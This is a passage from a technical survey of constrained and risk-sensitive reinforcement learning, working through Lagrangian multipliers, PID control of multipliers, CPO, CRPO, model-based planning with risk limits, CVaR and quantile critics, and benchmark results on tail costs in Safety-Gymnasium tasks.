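In the two-action problem, the agent chooses the safe action as long as ξ is below 0.1. At 0.1 the tie rule selects the risky action, which breaks the limit. The algorithm therefore returns the safe action and earns 1, while choosing each action with probability 1/2 would earn 2.

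In the 6×6 grid, the limit of 0.13 applied to all 25 cells that were not unsafe. The search began at ξ = 0 with the lowest-risk policy, whose average value was 0.442. Under this policy, the agent took long detours. From one cell near the middle, for example, it headed for the more distant goal because the nearer one was beside the unsafe cells. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64. The resulting policy was between the lowest-risk policy and the maximum-value policy, whose average value was 0.46, and still met the limit from every cell.

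Geibel and Wysotzki had expected oscillations because they discounted only the return. They saw none, which they attribute to the learning rate shrinking towards zero. This explanation is slightly worrying, because a vanishing learning rate would also stop a policy from changing before it had settled.

### What the zero-duality-gap theorem proves

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its budget (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because the return is not a concave function of the policy, and nonconcave problems often have a gap.

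The proof describes a policy by how often it leads the agent to each state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

A policy's occupation measure μ(s, a) is the discounted fraction of time it spends taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of μ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the cost has the same form. The average of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy. So if one policy has a return of 1 and a cost of 0, and another has a return of 3 and a cost of 0.2, some policy has a return of 2 and a cost of 0.1. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget d, and if Slater's condition also holds, there is no duality gap. In the example, this function is a straight line from 1 at d = 0 to 3 at d = 0.2, and its slope, 10, is the Lagrange multiplier.

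A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Suppose that it can match any policy to within ε in every state, where ε is the total difference in action probabilities. The lowest D(λ) for the network then falls short of the best return by at most:

(B_r + λ_ε B_c) × ε/(1 − γ)

B_r and B_c are the largest reward and cost per step, and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With B_r = B_c = 1, λ_ε = 10, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 11, and the highest possible return is 100.

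But Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use do not satisfy the assumption, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a single distribution. If the best policy is to pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a policy that follows a bell curve centred between the two sides will steer into the obstacle.

Their convergence result also assumes that training always gets within a fixed error of the best policy for the current λ, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. The result shows that D(λ) converges, but this is little evidence that the latest policy meets the budget. At λ = 10 in the example, D(λ) is exactly right, but the agent may take the risky action every time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers from the theorem that constrained problems are no harder than ordinary ones,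 apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. This is true of the best achievable value, but an agent that knows the multiplier still has to find the right mixture.

The theorem assumes the same discount factor, below 1, for return and cost, so it does not directly cover a limit on the undiscounted probability of failure. It also assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie within a range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

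In a small experiment by Paternain and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the training step. An agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges while avoiding the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the penalised problem exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per update of λ, the gap shrank more slowly. When the policy had to treat very large blocks of cells alike, the agent could not learn a successful route.

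### Lagrangian training

Most practical algorithms alternate between two updates. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, then measures its cost and adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(cost − d))

The constant K sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. The Car robot had a cost of about 59 under plain PPO, so with a budget of 25 and K = 0.01, λ would rise by 0.34 after the first update.

PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO for the policy update. PPO keeps the policy from changing too much at once by clipping the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action. The Lagrangian version trains one network to predict return and another to predict cost. It then scores an action by a combined advantage:

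A = (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ)

A_R is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average in that state, and A_C is the same difference for cost. With λ = 4, an action with A_R = 2 and A_C = 1 scores (2 − 4 × 1)/(1 + 4) = −0.4, so the agent becomes less likely to take it. Dividing by 1 + λ prevents a large λ from making policy changes too large.

SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag apply the same idea to algorithms that learn from stored experience. As *SGPC* (2026) describes, they choose the policy that minimises −Q_r + λQ_c, where Q_r and Q_c are the learned action values for reward and cost.

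*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) criticises several Lagrangian algorithms in OmniSafe, a widely used code library, for relying on heavily tuned heuristics. One of these is scaling the objective by the multiplier. Dividing by 1 + λ leaves the best policy for a given λ unchanged but affects how fast the agent learns it, so two programs called PPO-Lagrangian may behave quite differently.

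### Why the multiplier oscillates

Suppose the agent in the two-action problem always finds the best action for the current λ, with K = 1 and λ starting at 0. It takes the risky action, which exceeds the limit by 0.1, so λ rises by 0.1. This repeats for about 100 updates, and the policy exceeds the limit every time. Once λ reaches about 10, the agent switches back and forth between the two actions. On average it takes each about half the time, which is the right mixture, but no single policy it uses during training mixes the actions this way.

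A policy that changes gradually has a different problem. Let p follow the gradient of L while λ follows the excess cost:

dp/dt = 2 − 0.2λ

dλ/dt = K(0.2p − 0.1)

Differentiating the equation for p and inserting the one for λ gives:

d²p/dt² = −0.04K(p − 0.5)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. As long as p stays between 0 and 1 and λ stays above 0, p swings around 0.5 forever. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, so it peaks when the cost has fallen back to the budget. Its high value then pushes the cost below the budget.

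Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier in the training curves of the four-legged Doggo. In most Safety Gym environments, they saw oscillations or a slow return after overshooting the budget. Existing proofs of convergence require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke et al. point out that an agent may therefore go through many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

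One remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which subtracts an extra term that grows with the square of the error. At λ = 10, the objective in the example becomes:

2 − (k/2)(0.2p − 0.1)²

For any k above 0, the only maximum is at p = 0.5. The extra term breaks the tie between the mixtures, so the last policy, and not only the average, can converge. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* develops this approach and tests it on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each.

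### PID-controlled multipliers

Stooke and colleagues changed the multiplier's update instead. The standard rule responds only to the accumulated excess cost, which engineers call integral control. They added a proportional term for the present excess and a derivative term for a rising cost, as in the PID controllers that regulate many industrial processes. After each batch of experience with cost J, the method computes:

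Δ = J − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, J − previous J)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the standard rule. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost has just risen from 20 to 30, and the integral I was 100 before this update. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, the new multiplier is 0.5 + 1.05 + 1 = 2.55, while the standard rule gives 1.05. If the cost then drops to 22, the PID multiplier falls to 0.72, while the standard one falls only to 1.02.

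In the spring equation, the proportional term adds friction:

d²p/dt² = −0.04K_I(p − 0.5) − 0.04K_P dp/dt

With K_I = 1, a K_P of 10 is just enough to stop the swings altogether.

The experiments agree with this analysis. On the DoggoButton1 task, with budgets from 50 to 200, the cost oscillated under the standard rule with K_I = 0.01, and adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillations. Raising K_I under the standard rule also removed them, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and reduced the return. With the proportional term, the agent kept a high return over a wide range of K_I and exceeded the budget less during training. The derivative term also removed the overshoot.

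The controller settings depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the best λ by 10. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. The training curves on PointGoal1 were then nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

Later work is less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. In the paper's Car Goal test, the average cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes had a higher cost with PID control. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still found oscillations under PID control, which they blame on lag and sensitivity to the settings. Their replacement, a controller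 that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, reduced violations by 74% in the best case. The proportional term probably helps, but it has not removed the need for tuning.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) takes the budget into account before each update, whereas a multiplier reacts afterwards. From the current policy π, the algorithm (CPO) looks for a new policy π′ that solves:

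maximise E[π′(a | s)/π(a | s) × A_R(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π) + E[π′(a | s)/π(a | s) × A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

and KL(π, π′) ≤ δ

J_C(π) is the expected cost of the current policy, and the averages are over states and actions that this policy visits. The ratio π′/π corrects for how much more or less often the new policy would choose those actions. KL measures how much the two policies differ, so the last condition defines a trust region within which the predictions should hold.

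*TRC* (2023) explains how the algorithm makes this solvable for a neural network. It treats the return and the cost as linear in the change of parameters x and the KL term as quadratic:

maximise g·x, subject to J_C(π) − d + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of return and cost, and H describes how quickly the policy changes in each direction. A line search then shortens the step if the updated policy does not behave as predicted. When no step within the trust region can meet the cost limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost.

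In the two-action problem, suppose the trust region lets p change by at most 0.1 per update. Starting from p = 0.3, CPO raises p to 0.4 and then to 0.5, where the cost constraint prevents any further increase. p does not oscillate, because the predicted cost is exact in this problem.

With a neural network the prediction is only approximate, and the paper's Proposition 2 limits the cost after an update to:

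d + √(2δ) × γε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the cost may exceed the budget by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so this guarantee is empty. A much smaller δ would make it meaningful, but the agent would then learn very slowly. CPO's safety in practice therefore has to come from measurements.

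### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (2020) does without both a multiplier and a constrained subproblem. After each measurement of the cost, the agent takes one of two steps:

- If the cost is within the budget, allowing for a small tolerance, the agent updates its policy to increase the return and ignores the cost.
- If the cost is too high, it updates its policy to reduce the cost and ignores the return.

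When there are several constraints, the agent reduces the expected cost for one that it currently violates. Training can also start from a policy that exceeds the cost limit, which matters because most untrained policies do.

Suppose that p changes by 0.08 per step in the two-action problem, with no tolerance. At p = 0.48 the risk is 0.096, which is below the limit, so the agent raises p to 0.56. The risk is then 0.112, which is above the limit, so the agent lowers p back to 0.48. The policy stays near the best mixture, at a distance set by the step size. The agent responds immediately when the risk exceeds the limit, whereas the multiplier in the earlier example needed about 100 updates to reach 10. However, half of the policies still exceed the limit slightly, so the designer must make sure to keep one that doesn't.

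### Planning with a model

If the transition probabilities are known, an agent can plan instead of learning by trial and error. For a small MDP, a linear program over the occupation measure finds the best randomised policy exactly. But the program has a variable for every state-action pair. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) cites benchmarks of up to 752 states for an earlier method with formal guarantees.

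Before every action, the RAlph algorithm builds a tree of possible futures from the current state, in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero. The tree covers only a small part of the problem, so a learned predictor estimates the payoff and risk beyond its ends. RAlph then solves a linear program over the tree to find the action probabilities that give the highest expected payoff while keeping the estimated risk within the limit.

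In their example, action a earns 1 and leads to failure half the time, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Action b earns nothing and leads to a different state. The discount factor is 0.95 and the limit is 0.6. The predictor gives a future risk of 0.4 and a future payoff of 1 for staying, and 0.1 and 0 for the other state. If the agent takes a with probability x, the limit requires:

x(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) + (1 − x) × 0.1 ≤ 0.6

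So x can be at most 5/6. Since a has the higher payoff, the agent takes it with that probability.

The limit has to change after each move. Suppose the agent takes a for certain and survives. Seen from the start, its total risk is 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the risk from now on. To keep the total at 0.6, r can be at most 0.2, and this becomes the new limit. (Other methods carry a remaining budget forward as part of the state.)

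Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph on robots that collect gold in a maze with traps and on a gambler who chooses between safer and riskier bets. They compared it with RAMCP, a similar planner without a learned predictor, over 1,000 episodes per setting.

| Test | States | Risk limit | RAMCP: risk, payoff | RAlph: risk, payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.082, 31 | 0.094, 47 |
| Maze 3 | 1,136 | 0.1 | 0.649, 93 | 0.001, 282 |
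| Maze 4 | 6,553,600 | 0.1 | Ran out of time | 0.062, 1,311 |
| Maze 4 | 6,553,600 | None | Ran out of time | 0.110, 1,276 |
| Gambler | 50 | 0.05 | 0.234, 18 | 0.035, 23 |

RAlph's measured risk was within the limit in every test, though a measured risk of 0.094 is close enough to the limit of 0.1 that chance could account for the difference. In the largest maze, RAlph earned more reward with a limit than without one. A perfect planner would earn at least as much without the limit, since it could still choose any policy the limit allowed. RAlph probably did better with the limit because a cautious agent searches fewer states and so searches them better.

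In one small maze with a limit of zero, the robot could not drive towards the gold without risking a slip into a trap. After some tuning, RAlph learned to circle through four safe cells until a random slip carried it past the trap. Such results are not guaranteed, because if the predictor underestimates the risk beyond the tree, the linear program will accept actions that break the limit.

### Limits that apply to every state

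The limit in the two-action problem applies to one state. A designer may want it to hold from every state, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, but this adds another source of instability. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) demonstrates it with two ordinary states in a row between a failure and a goal.

In the state next to the failure, the agent chooses left or right and moves that way with probability 0.7. From the other state it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns. Each move costs 1, so going left, towards the failure, has the higher return because it ends the episode sooner. The risk limit is 0.85. The agent estimates the risk of an action by assuming that it follows its current policy afterwards:

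| Current policy | Estimated risk of left | Estimated risk of right |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Always left | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Under the policy "always right", going left appears to be within the limit, with an estimated risk of 0.82, so the agent switches to it. But that estimate assumed that the agent would go right on later visits. Once it always goes left, the risk is 0.89, which is over the limit, so it switches back, and the cycle repeats forever.

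Lee and colleagues want a deterministic policy because it is easier to explain, although a randomised one could meet the limit exactly by going left on 82% of visits. They let the agent take an action only if its estimated risk has been within the limit in every round so far, so going left stays forbidden after the first round in which its estimated risk is 0.89.

Early estimates are often wrong, however, and a single bad one would rule out an action permanently. The full algorithm therefore replaces rounds of learning with horizons. It computes the risk within one step, which does not depend on the policy, then within two steps, and so on up to N. An action is allowed if:

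max over n of ρₙ(s, a) ≤ limit, for n = 1 to N

As N grows, the set of allowed actions can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. In a cliff grid where half of all moves went in a random direction, the simple method kept switching for a wide range of limits around 0.8 and classified some unsafe policies as safe. The recursive version settled within 15 iterations and stayed within the limit, but it needs a model of the environment and may forbid acceptable actions.

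### Recent comparisons

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compared their algorithm, IP3O, with eight other constrained algorithms on three suites of simulated robots, using a cost budget of 25 throughout. On the speed-limit tasks for Ant and HalfCheetah, FOCOPS and PCPO earned more reward than IP3O but exceeded the budget. IP3O had the lowest violations overall on two of the suites and came close to the best on the third, the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks.

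IP3O replaces the multiplier with a fixed weight η on a curved penalty. If x is the cost minus the budget, the penalty is:

x, if x ≥ 0

α(exp(x/α) − 1), if x < 0

The agent gets a small bonus for staying below the budget, and the bonus levels off at α so that extreme caution brings no further gain. Hazra and colleagues state that any η at least as large as the best Lagrange multiplier leads to the same solution as the original problem. The two-action problem is a counterexample. Its best multiplier is 10. With η = 20 and α = 0.5, the coin flip scores 2, but always taking the safe action scores 1 + 20 × 0.091 = 2.8. The agent therefore gives up half of the achievable return. This error makes the agent too cautious, which fits the low violations in the paper's results. Hazra and colleagues also chose α separately for each suite (0.5, 0.1 and 1), which gives IP3O an advantage if the rival methods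 ran with standard settings.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise reports that its own algorithm, C3PO, stayed within the budget for most of training on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. New algorithms tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them, so a benchmark from a paper that isn't proposing its own algorithm is more informative.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) is a benchmark built from practical planning problems in operations research. Algorithms that learn from fresh data and limit the size of each update, including CPO, FOCOPS and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, gave the most stable results, though CPO was never the best. DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, which reuse stored data, were less consistent, and controller-based methods were only occasionally competitive. Ray and colleagues had similarly found that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better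 in Safety Gym. A Lagrangian multiplier added to TRPO or PPO is therefore a sensible first choice for a new task, provided the designer selects a final policy whose measured cost meets the budget rather than simply taking the last one from training.

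## Limiting the worst episodes

A policy that meets its budget on average can still have some episodes with very high costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of every 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the usual budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes average 100. A Lagrangian method treats this policy like one with a cost of 10 in every episode, because the multiplier responds only to the mean.

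### Variance, exponential utility and CVaR

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example it is:

0.9 × (0 − 10)² + 0.1 × (100 − 10)² = 900

An agent can maximise its expected return minus a multiple of the variance, E[R] − k × Var(R), a criterion borrowed from portfolio selection. But variance counts unusually good episodes in the same way as unusually bad ones. For example, a policy with a cost of 100 in ten of 100 episodes and 0 in the rest has a variance of 900, and so does a policy with a cost of 100 in 90 episodes and 0 in the other ten.

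Exponential utility gives extra weight to bad outcomes only. The agent maximises:

U = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

A negative β makes the objective risk-averse. If the return is minus the cost C, this means minimising (1/b) log E[exp(bC)], where b = −β. In the example, this adjusted cost is 15.9 for b = 0.01 and 77 for b = 0.1, and it approaches the worst cost, 100, as b grows. For small b it is roughly the mean plus b/2 times the variance, which gives 14.5 for b = 0.01.

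The exponential makes this objective hard to compute. With b = 1, a program has to handle exp(100), which is too large for the 32-bit numbers that most neural networks use. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, saw the problem even in a 10×10 grid with a cliff. The agent took a long detour around the cliff with β = −1 and walked along the edge with β = 1, but with β = −10 the learned values exploded and it never reached the goal. To fix this, they had the network output the logarithm of the exponential value, and they normalised and clipped its gradients. Over ten training runs on each of three MuJoCo tasks, their method did better than an earlier algorithm with the same objective.

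Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, from u = 1 − α to 1

F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. In the example it is 0 up to u = 0.9 and 100 above that. CVaR is therefore 100 for α = 0.1, (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 100)/0.2 = 50 for α = 0.2, and 10, the ordinary mean, for α = 1. A common shortcut is to average all costs at or above the (1 − α)-quantile, but this can fail when many episodes have the same cost. For α = 0.2 the 0.8-quantile is 0, so the shortcut averages every episode and gives 10 instead of 50. (Some papers state the fraction left out instead, so their CVaR at 0.9 is the same as CVaR at 0.1 here.)

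If CVaR₀.₁ is within the budget, at most 10% of episodes exceed the budget, since otherwise the whole worst tenth would be above it. Because costs are never negative, CVaR₀.₁ is at most ten times the mean. A designer who wants a worst-tenth average of at most 25 could therefore set an ordinary budget of 2.5 on the mean cost, if the agent can meet it and still do its task.

### Low variance, frequent failure

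In Granados and Pacheco's MuJoCo tasks, the "risky" region only added zero-mean random noise to the reward, so the agent was learning to make its return predictable rather than to stay out of unsafe states.

Geibel and Wysotzki's tank example shows that an agent's return can have no variance even when the agent often enters unsafe states. An agent that always sets the outflow to its ideal rate of 0.8 gets the highest possible return, 0, in every episode. But the tank's level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. With the inflows they specify, the level after four steps has a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of about 0.02, so it is above the limit about 30% of the time.

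They then tried a learning algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch, which has a parameter that shifts behaviour from risk-seeking to risk-averse. The parameter had no useful effect. The constant outflow has the same return in the best and worst cases, so even the most risk-averse setting gave the agent no incentive to change it.

The measure therefore has to apply to the cost, which records unsafe states, rather than to the return. Even then, variance is a poor choice. If failure ends the episode and has a cost of 1 and a probability of p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is zero for a policy that always fails. CVaR is p/α when p ≤ α. Limiting CVaR₀.₁ to 0.5 is then the same as limiting the probability of failure to 5%, so for terminal failures CVaR adds nothing to a direct limit on that probability. It becomes useful when costs accumulate and some episodes are much worse than others.

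### Learning a distribution of costs

An ordinary safety critic predicts only the expected cost, which is not enough to calculate CVaR. A quantile critic predicts several quantiles of the future cost instead. For a quantile τ, such as 0.95, it learns by minimising:

loss = τ × |δ|, if the estimate is too low

loss = (1 − τ) × |δ|, if the estimate is too high

Here δ is the target minus the estimate. For τ = 0.95, an estimate that is too low gives a loss 19 times as large as one that is too high by the same amount. In the example with costs of 0 and 100, an estimate of 0 has an average loss of 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 = 9.5, and an estimate of 100 has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the critic correctly learns 100. For τ = 0.5, the losses are 5 and 45, so it learns 0.

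The target is the cost just received plus the discounted estimate of a quantile for the next state and action. Most implementations also square small errors, which makes training smoother. An implicit quantile network takes τ as an input, so it can estimate any quantile. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* both use one to estimate CVaR, by averaging quantiles drawn at random from the top fraction α.

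Estimates of CVaR become less reliable further out in the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that if the root mean square error over all quantiles is ε, the error in CVaR for the worst fraction α of episodes is at most ε/√α. With ε = 2, the bound is 6.3 for the worst tenth of episodes and 20 for the worst hundredth.

### WCSAC

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, built CVaR into SAC-Lagrangian. They begin with an agent that can move or stay put at each of two steps. Each move earns 1 and costs 1, and the limit on expected cost is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 meets the limit, with an expected cost of 1.8, but it moves both times in 81% of episodes and then has a cost of 2. (The excess is only 0.05, so the example shows how often a policy can break the limit, not how badly.)

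Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), assumes that the future cost follows a bell curve. One network predicts its mean Q_c and another its variance V_c, and a formula gives the tail:

CVaR_α(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) + √V_c(s, a) × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. For α = 0.1 the last factor is 1.755. The agent then maximises:

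E[Q_r(s, a) − λ × CVaR_α(s, a)] + entropy bonus

Q_r is the action value for reward. As in ordinary Lagrangian training, the weight λ rises while the predicted CVaR is above the limit. With α = 1, the constraint becomes the limit on the mean.

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on a navigation task with fixed hazards and a cost limit of 15. They trained each algorithm three times and ran 100 test episodes per trained agent.

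| Algorithm | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within the limit, but almost all of that cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes, which had higher costs than the worst tenth for the agent with no limit. Only WCSAC with α = 0.1 kept the cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return of the six agents.

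The formula's weakness is its assumption that costs follow a bell curve. For the policy with costs of 0 and 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the formula gives a CVaR₀.₁ of 62.7 when the true value is 100. For α = 0.5 it overestimates, giving 33.9 when the true value is 20. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) makes the same criticism for costs with heavy tails or several peaks. A later version of the method by the same group, in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (2023), uses quantile regression, which doesn't assume a bell curve.

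### The tail of a state and the tail of an episode

Even a perfect quantile critic may not reveal the risk of a very costly episode, because it predicts the spread of costs from a given state and leaves out the variation between starting states. Suppose nine layouts out of ten are harmless, and the tenth always leads to a cost of 100. If the agent can see the layout, the cost is certain from the start, so the CVaR of each starting state equals its mean, either 0 or 100. These CVaRs average 10, the same as the mean cost. WCSAC adjusts λ by averaging CVaR over stored states, so with a limit of 25 it could leave λ at zero.

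*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* avoids this by adjusting λ from the CVaR of the total costs in recent episodes, which would be 100 in this example. Its critic still supplies the penalty for each action. The paper gives a different reason for adjusting λ this way. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, a λ that depends on the critic stays too low. On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each, the method had the lowest or tied-lowest mean cost on seven. But the results table lists only mean costs, so it does not show whether the method controlled the tail.

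*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) smooths the violation costs seen in training into a distribution and adds its CVaR as a penalty to the loss of a single quantile critic. The paper reports that a simulated robot reached more goals and had fewer collisions than with risk-neutral methods. *BCPPO* (2026) keeps the ordinary limit on mean cost and adds a penalty where several cost critics disagree. Disagreement shows that a prediction is sensitive to how the critic was trained, and the paper does not treat it as the probability of a costly episode.

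### Risk profiles with and without constraints

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, do without a learned distribution. They collect a batch of 30 complete episodes, sort them by total reward, and let the bad ones count for more in the policy update. A risk profile sets the weights. Their pessimistic profile comes from a function used to price insurance:

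w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η), with η = 0.5

An episode's weight depends on the slope of w at its rank p, where p runs from 0 for the worst episode to 1 for the best. The slope is 1.67 at p = 0.1, 0.88 at p = 0.5 and 0.47 at p = 0.9. An episode at p = 0.1 therefore counts about 3.6 times as much as one at p = 0.9, while CVaR₀.₁ would count only the worst three of the 30. Setting η = 0 weights all episodes equally, and a negative η gives better episodes more weight.

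They tested the profiles in Safety Gym, with the Point and Car robots on the harder level of all three tasks and five training runs each. In the tests without a constraint, each unsafe event had a fixed penalty. The pessimistic agents earned more total reward than PPO and TRPO and had lower costs in five of the six environments. A milder profile with η = 0.25 did the same in the sixth.

For the constrained problem, Markowitz and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with an adjustable multiplier. They set the cost limit at half the total that an agent that ignores costs would accumulate. At that limit, the pessimistic agents earned more reward than FOCOPS and two other Lagrangian methods in all six environments. Sorting the episodes slowed training by only 13% to 16%.

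Pessimism raises the average reward partly because learning from bad episodes keeps the policy more random for longer, so the agent explores more. Exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because the FOCOPS agents were consistently more random and still earned less. Markowitz and colleagues think that a pessimistic agent also improves most where it does worst, and moves on to another weakness once it has fixed one. Optimistic agents keep refining what they already do well.

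The constraint in these experiments still applies to the expected cost. The profile changes which episodes the agent learns from but does not limit the cost of the worst ones.

### Tail costs of standard algorithms

In a study from October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming measured that cost directly. They trained five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a budget of 25, then ran each final policy without random actions for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. They measured the tail by the average cost of the ten worst episodes, and called a policy tail-safe if this was at most 25.

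| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
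| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |

None of the nine combinations was tail-safe, and only CPO on PointGoal1 was safe on average. The other eight exceeded the budget even on average, a more basic failure that reporting mean costs would have revealed. A later experiment on a fourth task, PointPush1, shows a hidden tail more clearly. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 there, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 76. That is close to the maximum of ten times the mean, so those episodes accounted for nearly all of the cost.

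### Four stricter methods that failed

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 38 training runs in total:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) predicts from which states the agent can avoid violations. The agent pursues reward in those states and only tries to reduce violations elsewhere.
- Budget as state (4 runs) adds the unspent part of the budget to the agent's observations and replaces the reward with a penalty once it is used up.
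- A tail-driven Lagrangian (12 runs) adjusts the multiplier from the worst costs in the last ten episodes.
- A quantile critic (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of the cost and penalises each action by its CVaR.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the tail-driven and quantile methods had almost no return at any setting, and the cost of their worst tenth of episodes was between 200 and 420.

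Surprisingly, an agent can give up its task and still have such high-cost episodes. Curves of cost over time show that in the worst navigation episodes of a related agent, violations built up over much of the episode, as they would if the robot entered a hazard and stayed there. An agent that has learned mainly to avoid entering hazards may be poor at getting out of one, though Tetteh and Fleming did not test this.

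Each of the 38 runs used a different configuration, and none was repeated with another random seed. Only 16 of the constrained agents on PointGoal1 went through the full 100-episode test. The tail-driven multiplier had very little data, since the worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode. The methods failed consistently, which is good evidence that they do not work as configured but weak evidence that the tail cannot be controlled.

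### Success on the speed-limit tasks

The results were much better on locomotion tasks with a speed limit. For these tests, Tetteh and Fleming built OQ-SAC, a variant of SAC with three quantile critics for the cost. The penalty on an action is the average of the four highest of its 16 predicted cost quantiles. While collecting data, the agent shifts each action slightly towards higher reward and lower cost, and uses optimistic estimates for uncertain actions. The multiplier is fixed by hand for each task.

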